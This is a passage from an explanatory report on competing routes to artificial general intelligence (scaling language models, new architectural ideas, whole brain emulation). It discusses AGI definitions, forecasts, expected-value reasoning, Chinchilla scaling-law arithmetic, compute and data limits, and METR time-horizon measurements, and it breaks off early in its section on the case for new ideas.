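# Competing routes to artificial general intelligence, and how expected-value reasoning treats the unlikely ones

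## What counts as a route to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans across a wide range of fields. People who expect AGI disagree about how to build it. Many think larger versions of today's language models will be enough. Others think these models lack something that size will not add, and a smaller number have proposed copying a human brain in software instead of designing a system from scratch. Some people doubt that any of these approaches will work. Here, a route is a way of building AGI that could succeed or fail independently of the others.

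### Definitions, and the dates that hang on them

The definition above is one of many in use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, adopts a similar one, based on the phrase "most economically valuable work" from the charter of the AI company OpenAI. It also lists seven others. Some differ in how good the system must be, such as as good as a typical worker in most professions, or as good as the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others use different criteria. "Transformative AI", for instance, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, without specifying what it can do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar than "skilled",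 defining AGI as performing at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually everything.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later, though the two phrases sound similar. The 2047 figure should also be read with care, because Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. Metaculus, a forecasting website that pools its users' predictions, must write criteria that somebody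 can check, and such criteria tend to be narrower and easier to meet. Its median date of about 2033, as of early 2026, is therefore for an easier milestone than the ones in many of the surveys.

A forecaster also has to decide which stage to predict a date for. A capability may exist inside one company well before products include it, and the products may spread for years before they affect productivity or employment figures. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

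This became a practical matter in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. By some older definitions, AGI had already existed for years. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that early language models were already general because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. This view treats breadth and level of skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be broad but barely articulate.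 The definition at the head of this section requires both breadth and skill, which excludes the calculator and the early language models.

### Neural networks, training and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. Under that rule, a unit with inputs 3 and 2 and parameters 0.5 and −1 has a total of −0.5, so it outputs zero. If the second parameter were −0.5 instead, the unit would output 0.5. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

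A training program sets these parameters, which start at more or less arbitrary values. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the error, and changes every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a network that developers first train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a great mass of text. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that doing this well demands considerable knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding it for useful answers or correct solutions.

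"Compute" is the field's informal word for computing resources. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, a little under four months, contributes 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

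Compute matters to the dispute over routes partly because it has grown steadily. Genewein and colleagues break the growth into three yearly factors: about 1.5 from better hardware per dollar, 2.5 from higher spending, and 3 from algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. They stress that every factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain. The tenfold figure does not measure gains in ability. To estimate those, people who expect scale to suffice use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its parameters, training data and compute.

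### Bostrom's list

The best-known list of routes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group that year, gives his five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom was listing ways to reach superintelligence, meaning any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Superintelligence is a higher target than AGI and does not have to be artificial, so the list needs some sorting before this report can use it.

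Artificial intelligence is the broadest item, and Bostrom divided it further in The Conversation the same year. Programmers might borrow a few principles from the brain without copying its details, work down from mathematics, or rely on brute force. One example of brute force is genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate programs, vary the better ones and discard the rest. He thought that massive hardware could to some extent substitute for deep insight. Much of the present argument about whether larger language models will suffice or AGI needs new ideas falls within this one item on his list. It makes sense to treat larger models and new ideas as separate routes, since one could fail where the other succeeds.

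Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular brain in fine detail, mapping its connections, and running a model of the whole brain on a computer. Bostrom judged that this would need very sophisticated technology but no new deep theoretical breakthrough. An emulation of one physicist would presumably be good at physics and unable to do a surgeon's work. But anyone who could emulate one specialist could probably emulate many, and together the emulations would do skilled work across a wide range of fields. Such a collection would meet the definition of AGI, if a little awkwardly.

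The remaining three do not produce AGI themselves. The Conversation article describes biological enhancement through genetic engineering, and *SRG 4*, the reading group's next instalment, adds "iterated embryo selection", many rounds of selection within one human generation. These methods would produce cleverer people, who might well build AGI sooner, as Bostrom expected. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* therefore shows enhancement feeding into both artificial intelligence and emulation. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to yield superintelligence because implants carry serious health risks, the senses already move information in and out of the brain in ways that are hard to beat, and the brain itself is probably the bottleneck. People also could not simply download knowledge from each other, since each brain represents concepts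 differently.

Networks and organisations improve through better communication, better incentives and fewer bureaucratic failures. An organisation made of people is not an AI system, however capable it becomes. One that combines people and AI is harder to classify. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, one participant claimed that a team of humans with ever better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. For classification, the reply seems right, because such a team depends on the AI route already being well advanced.

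Genewein and colleagues give a newer list of four pathways: scaling, paradigm shifts, large collectives of AI agents, and AI systems that improve AI systems. These lead from AGI to ASI, so they begin where the routes discussed here end. That leaves three direct routes to AGI: scaling, new ideas and emulation.

### RAND's three types of forecaster

Forecasters today rarely start from Bostrom's list. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three types by what they believe about how AI progresses.

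Scaling maximalists expect current architectures to reach AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, given more compute and help from AI with the research. They accept that algorithms may improve along the way but regard this as incidental. Sarma and colleagues cite as an example Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models might perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years.

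Paradigm-shift advocates think that AGI needs significant work beyond scaling. The most optimistic expect targeted changes of architecture to close the gap by the 2030s or 2040s. The most sceptical expect deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to hit fundamental limits, which would delay AGI until the 2050s or later. Sarma and colleagues place Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has proposed an alternative design, within this type, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus towards its sceptical end. Sarma and colleagues also say that people of this type all believe the path to AGI runs through deep learning. This fits the optimists better than the sceptics, for whom their own summary table lists a new paradigm as necessary.

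Many economic skeptics, the third type, could accept an early date for AGI. They doubt that the economy would change quickly once it existed, because firms reorganise slowly, robots and factories take time to build, and regulators or workers may resist. History gives them some support, since productivity across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a separate dimension of disagreement. Someone can be a scaling maximalist about the technology and an economic skeptic about its effects, so economic skepticism has little bearing on which route is likely to work.

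Some people's views fit more than one type. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has a timeline like the maximalists', but his list of unsolved problems could also come from a paradigm-shift advocate. He now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, having said in December 2025 that it could be five to ten years away. In April 2026 he said researchers still had to solve continuous learning, memory and reasoning.

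Two cautions apply to the typology. Sarma and colleagues synthesize published forecasts without adding new data, and they disclose that language models drafted most of the text under human direction and checking. The typology also omits brain emulation, which reflects the current forecasting debate but is not evidence that emulation is impossible.

### Four claims about a route

Someone who says AGI could come from copying a brain might mean that the route is possible in principle, that it is feasible in practice, that people will pursue it, or that it will produce AGI first. People arguing about AGI easily shift between these claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

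A route is possible in principle if the laws of nature allow it, and practicable if people could carry it out with the resources and time they might realistically have. Some routes are possible in principle but far from practicable. Evolution produced human intelligence, so researchers could in theory produce it by running a similar process on a computer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* relays Bostrom's rough calculation that the computing power required would put this out of reach for a century, barring more efficient methods. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, is a more extreme case. Bostrom remarked that the computing power it would need is physically impossible, and Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it.

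Whether anyone will pursue a feasible route depends on money, law and taste. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Sarma and colleagues cite this figure as an implicit forecast, but note that some firms may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind. By contrast, a participant in the *SRG 4* discussion predicted that anyone who funded embryo selection for intelligence would be denounced from many sides.

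Competent work on one route to general intelligence may help another route succeed first. Bostrom expected that work towards brain emulation would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation.

In an older survey, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at conferences on AGI, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation; among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, none did. This difference doesn't show that the two groups disagreed about whether emulation can work. The question was about contribution, so a respondent who thought emulation feasible but slow had good reason to leave it off.

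The four claims also have different probabilities. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that emulation is possible in principle. She gives it a 50 per cent chance of being practicable if it is possible, a 60 per cent chance of being pursued to completion if it is practicable, and a 20 per cent chance of arriving first if it is completed. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 6 per cent, so she can be nearly certain that emulation is possible and still think it quite unlikely that the first AGI will be an emulation.

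### Probability and importance

Deciding how much attention emulation deserves requires an expected-value calculation, not just that 6 per cent. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The owner of a new phone might face a 50 per cent chance of scuffing the back over the next year, which would cost £10 to repair, and a 5 per cent chance of breaking the screen, which would cost £200. Her expected loss is 0.5 × £10 = £5 from scuffs and 0.05 × £200 = £10 from a broken screen. The broken screen accounts for two thirds of the £15 total, even though it will probably not happen.

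A route's probability corresponds to the 5 per cent and its importance to the £200. Evidence about neuroscience, algorithms or funding is relevant to the probability, while the importance depends on how good or bad the world would be if AGI came that way. An estimate of one can be right when the estimate of the other is wrong. Planners routinely use this distinction; Sarma and colleagues, for example, note that a conflict over Taiwan calls for comprehensive planning even if it seems unlikely.

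A decision also depends on what someone can do about an outcome. Suppose a phone owner has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking her screen, which would cost her £200. A case that halves that chance but does nothing about scuffs saves her £5 a year on average, so if it lasts only a year, it is worth buying at £4 but not at £8. She could not work this out without some idea of how well the case works. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that a decision-maker who learns from a forecast that an event has a 20 per cent chance still knows little about whether a given course of action would change it.

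## The case that scaling language models is enough

People who expect language models to reach AGI usually argue that a model's error at predicting text falls predictably as developers add parameters, training data and compute, and that models with lower error have so far been able to do more kinds of tasks. They add that developers can keep increasing all three inputs for some years, so the trend may continue all the way to AGI. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that this will happen with only incremental improvements to present methods.

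Researchers have measured the fall in error carefully, and few people dispute it. Most of the disagreement is about whether lower error brings general ability and how long the inputs can keep growing.

### Why anyone expected size to be enough

Part of the case is historical. General methods that can use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal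 tract. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers work as if they will always have the same amount. Building in human knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress then levels off.

This history supports the scaling hypothesis less directly than it may seem to. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he did not discuss language models. He also wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model that learns from human text arguably contains a great deal of what people have discovered. The history is a good reason to bet on general methods that use a lot of computation, but a much weaker reason to think that scaling language models is enough to reach AGI.

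Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) applied the idea to language models. Branwen, an independent writer, was reacting to GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had only trained it to predict text. What Branwen called the strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have found an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind at the time, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a general intelligence one by one, although each part will then improve with size.

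Branwen argued that learning to predict text should produce intelligence, and traced how a model's error, measured in bits per character, falls during training. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and punctuation to 3 or 4. At around 2, sentences start to make sense. The remaining mistakes are rarer and take more understanding to fix. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, choosing "she" over "he" changes one letter, and always getting such pronouns right instead of guessing would lower the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Humans manage about 0.7 bits. In Branwen's view, the gap between a good model and a human consists of everything the model fails to understand, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or whether a character is still alive.

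He admitted that this argument had never convinced him by itself, because training might have required more text than exists, or the models might have stopped improving while they were still poor. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving at about the rate that results from smaller models had suggested. His follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), concluded that the hypothesis "holds up". The 2020 essay had also asked whether people would soon be discussing much larger models, trained on text, images and video, inside agents that learn by reward across thousands of tasks. An editor's note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes."

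Recent versions of the case rely more on trends than on a theory of text prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) suggests that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in task length holds. Genewein and colleagues write that AI development might keep its recent pace without major blockers until at least the end of the decade, which would mean about a thousand times more effective compute than today. They add that the current paradigm may equally reach its natural limits by then.

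### The scaling laws

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30.

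Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on scale. They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, given enough data. Ten times the compute, used optimally, multiplied it by about 0.89. The network's shape hardly mattered by comparison, as deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones of the same size differed by only a few per cent. Returns diminished when only the parameters or only the data grew, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves would have to flatten eventually.

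"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) implied that a developer with ten times more compute should train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this approach, and over the next two years they built models with as many as 530 billion parameters but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had set up their training runs. Training programs make smaller adjustments as a run proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made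 short runs look worse than they needed to.

To test the finding, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

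Chinchilla's 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but many developers have since gone far beyond it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's LLaMA-3 8B used about 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. The rule gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users can save money by training a smaller model for much longer.

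### Why parameters alone are not enough

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from limited parameters, and B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from limited data and training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

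For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10<sup>10</sup>, so the parameter term is about 0.083. D is 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so the data term is about 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. The table shows how the loss changes as the inputs grow, with these constants and with a corrected set from 2024.

| Inputs | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
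| Ten times the parameters, same data | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Same parameters, ten times the data | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Adding parameters shrinks only the parameter term. If the data is unchanged, the data term stays at 0.163, so with the original constants the loss cannot fall below about 1.85, however many parameters are added. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold lowers it to 1.81. Even if the formula is exactly right, a developer who adds only parameters will eventually find that adding more barely reduces the loss.

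Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so increasing both N and D tenfold takes a hundred times the compute. This halves the part of the loss that training can remove, from about 0.25 to about 0.12. The probability the model gives the right token, as a geometric average, rises from about 14 per cent to about 16 per cent. An ideal predictor would reach only 18 per cent. These differences look tiny, so the case for scaling depends heavily on what a model has to know to achieve them.

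In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants by reconstructing 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original graphs and fitting the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term noticeably. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Their constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter would be best, but they had trained Chinchilla on 20, which is about what the refit gives. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, ten times the parameters and data gives a loss of 1.886, hardly better than the 1.892 from unlimited parameters alone. The limit still holds, because growing only the parameters never brings the loss below 1.89, while continuing to grow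 both can bring it close to 1.82.

A bigger worry is that the formula predicts the test losses of large models rather poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs from the same dataset and tested it on larger ones. The formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, and using it to forecast several years ahead means extrapolating across a very wide gap.

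### How long the inputs can grow

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take two years. Physical compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so without better algorithms the same increase would take a little over three years. Algorithms may be improving faster than the tenfold estimate assumes. It uses an improvement of about threefold a year, but Genewein and colleagues also cite a more recent figure of about sixfold.

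Spending is the input most likely to slow first. At its recent rate of growth, the $300 billion that the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2025 would become about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly the annual output of the United States. If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms could still multiply what a fixed budget buys by about 4.5 a year (1.5 × 3). But about two thirds of that progress, measured in orders of magnitude, would come from researchers' ideas for better algorithms, so a sceptic could fairly ask whether it still counts as scaling.

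### The brain as a yardstick

Loss curves don't show how low the loss must fall to reach AGI, so forecasters have used the human brain as a reference point. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Training adjusts a network's parameters somewhat as learning adjusts the strength of synapses, so people often compare the number of parameters with the number of synapses. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the brain has about 570 to 5,700 times as many synapses. The comparison is loose, because a synapse is biologically complicated and may do more or less useful work than a parameter.

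Joseph Carlsmith compared computation instead, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts with the number of signals that arrive at synapses each second, perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) per signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. After considering other methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain does, and unlikely that it would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. His estimate assumes the right software and doesn't cover how to find it.

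Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, turned this into a forecast of transformative AI in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Her anchors are biological reference points for how much compute training might take. A person aged about 32 has lived for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second the brain has done about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of learning. She estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history did about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, which were for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She combined the estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and got a median of about 2050.

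In 2022 she moved this to about 2040. Chinchilla has since used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, over half of the lifetime figure, and later models have far exceeded that figure without becoming AGI. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but she had given it only about 5 per cent of her weight. She was too cautious about algorithms. She assumed that improvements would halve the compute needed for a given result every two or three years, whereas a factor of 3 a year halves it in under eight months. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based forecasts now centre on the 2030s, though they want independent researchers to test the models behind them much more rigorously than anyone has so far.

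The brain comparison is most useful against the claim that AGI must need an impossible amount of computation. It supports scaling less well, because brains show what a certain amount of computation can achieve with the brain's way of learning, and a worse learning method could need vastly more.

### What "scaling" covers now

In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, which concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was the better model. This happened because OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by extending the later stages of training than by enlarging the initial text-prediction stage. Epoch expected overall training compute to grow again with GPT-6.

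Those later stages increasingly consist of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. In the essay *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) explains why this gets easier as models improve. If a model solves a long problem once in a hundred attempts, the training program has a success to reward. With practice, the model might succeed ten times in a hundred and then ninety, and the developer can then set harder problems. The method works best when a program can check the answer, for example by running code.

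Developers also let models use more computation when answering. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and choose between them. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Together with better algorithms, this extra computation can improve a model a great deal without adding parameters.

Some researchers would go further and replace one model with many. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that scaling a single model cannot be enough. If each task has its own best parameters, a model that minimises its average error over all tasks will compromise and do worse on each than a specialist would. They calculate that a system which sends each task to the right specialist needs exponentially fewer examples than a single model. However, they assume that the system sorts tasks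 almost perfectly, and that each specialist exploits the simple structure of its task while the single model does not. A large network can develop its own internal specialists, so the comparison is probably unfair to it. The specialists may also be large language models, in which case many people would see the system's success as another form of scaling.

Judging the hypothesis depends on what "scaling" means. If it means only training ever larger models to predict text, developers have moved on. A broader version that includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which Branwen partly foresaw in 2020, fits recent progress much better. But it is also harder to refute, because people can describe almost any successful change as an incremental improvement. A believer should be able to name in advance a change that would not count as scaling, such as a model that keeps learning from each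 user after its release.

### Two measures of progress

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, which Sarma and colleagues note often happens to leading benchmarks within two years. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-5 about 150 in August 2025. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the model of that name scored 167. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. A more recent Epoch estimate puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

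No particular score on the index corresponds to AGI, and a point has no everyday meaning. The index also tracks ability over time, not over compute, and GPT-5 shows that the two trends can differ. Someone who believes in the broader version of scaling would expect a steady rise, but a series of good ideas could produce the same rise, and those ideas might run out.

The research organisation METR uses a more intuitive unit, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the full series since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to a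 fifth. Several later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months.

METR's newest measurements are much less certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long. When a model succeeds at almost every task, METR cannot tell at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. The trend may well have continued through the summer of 2026, but METR cannot confirm that from its data.

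With a doubling every four months, a 16-hour time horizon would reach a working month of about 167 hours in a little over thirteen months. This is the sort of calculation behind Anthropic's remark about tasks that take weeks. A time horizon depends on the tasks, though, and a model that completes a long, well-specified programming job half the time may still do poorly in a real job, which involves vague instructions, other people, and mistakes that nobody notices until later. An employer would usually want a success rate well above half, and the horizon for 80 per cent success is shorter.

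### Will the text run out?

Since data has to grow along with parameters, a shortage of text could stop the trend even with plenty of money and chips. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated that humans have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that the best model for 292 trillion tokens would have 10 trillion parameters and take 1.75 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train, about 30,000 times the compute they used for Chinchilla. Their formula gives such a model a loss of about 1.74. A single run on nearly all usable text would therefore remove about four fifths of the avoidable loss that Chinchilla still had, and the corrected constants give a slightly larger share. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation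 is enormous, but it suggests that text prediction could still improve a good deal before the data runs out, provided that developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter. At LLaMA-3 8B's ratio, a model with only 160 billion parameters would use up the whole stock.

Patel wrote his essay as a debate between a sceptic and a believer, and his sceptic makes the problem look much worse. The sceptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper reliably might need 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP and 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. Training on the same text several times or adding images would help a little, but neither would increase the data exponentially year after year. The believer replies that models will generate their own training data. The sceptic answers that, as of December 2023, nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities.

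That answer has become less convincing. Models that combine reinforcement learning with long reasoning have driven much of the progress since 2024, and each attempt at a problem produces new training data. Genewein and colleagues think that data from simulations and from acting in the real world could solve the data shortage fairly smoothly.

This seems more likely to work in programming and mathematics than elsewhere, because a program can check the results in those fields. A model can write a million proofs and keep the correct ones, but it cannot find out by itself which business plans would have worked.

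### Does lower error bring general ability?

The strongest objection to this argument accepts nearly all of it. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nost accepted that loss would keep falling, that it might eventually match the ideal predictor's, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But nost questioned how quickly scaling would produce useful intelligence, which might take ten times more compute or 10<sup>100</sup> times more. Most of what people mean by AGI might emerge only with the last tiny reduction in loss.

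Branwen had made almost the same observation and found it hopeful. If the last fractions of a bit contain the deepest understanding, then small improvements near the end matter a lot. But those improvements also require the most compute, so the observation supports nost's view at least as well as Branwen's.

The usual reply is that scaling had already made models smarter, since GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 could not. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he appears to have compared GPT-2's loss in bits (3.32) with GPT-3's in natural units (1.73). GPT-2's loss in natural units is about 2.30, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. If anything, this strengthens his argument, because a smaller fall in loss brought the same gain in ability.

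nost questioned the gain itself. On most tasks in OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did about as well from examples in its prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after extra training on the task. Perhaps the larger model was mainly better at guessing what the testers wanted. On this view future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and no smarter than GPT-2 in any important way. By the time the post appeared, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it.

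The prediction now looks wrong. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. Patel's sceptic had likewise pointed out that GPT-4 solved only 1.7 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of realistic programming work, but METR's time horizons have grown enormously since then. Patel himself saw a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptic was right.

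None of this shows that lower loss on text produced these results. The systems were also trained with reinforcement learning and given time to reason, and they are most impressive in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. Feedback in management and medicine is slow, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Neither the loss curves nor METR's mostly software-based tasks show whether the same training methods would work in those fields.

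## The case that new ideas are needed

The new-ideas view is that AGI needs at least one advance in architecture or learning method that scaling will not supply. Most people who hold it accept the scaling laws and expect larger language models to keep improving, but think something about the design or training of these models will keep them from reaching AGI.

Researchers who agree that current approaches are missing something agree much less about what it is. Candidates include a model of the physical world, learning from experience, generalising from a few examples, learning after release, and explicit symbols. Many researchers would pick more than one. But each proposed gap needs its own solution, and evidence against one proposal may have no bearing on the others.

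### No model of the physical world

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. Early that year he told the news agency AFP that larger language models alone would never reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). According to Sarma and colleagues, he thinks that models that write text one token at a time lack a world model, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. For example, a shopper can foresee that pulling the bottom tin out of a stack would make the stack fall.

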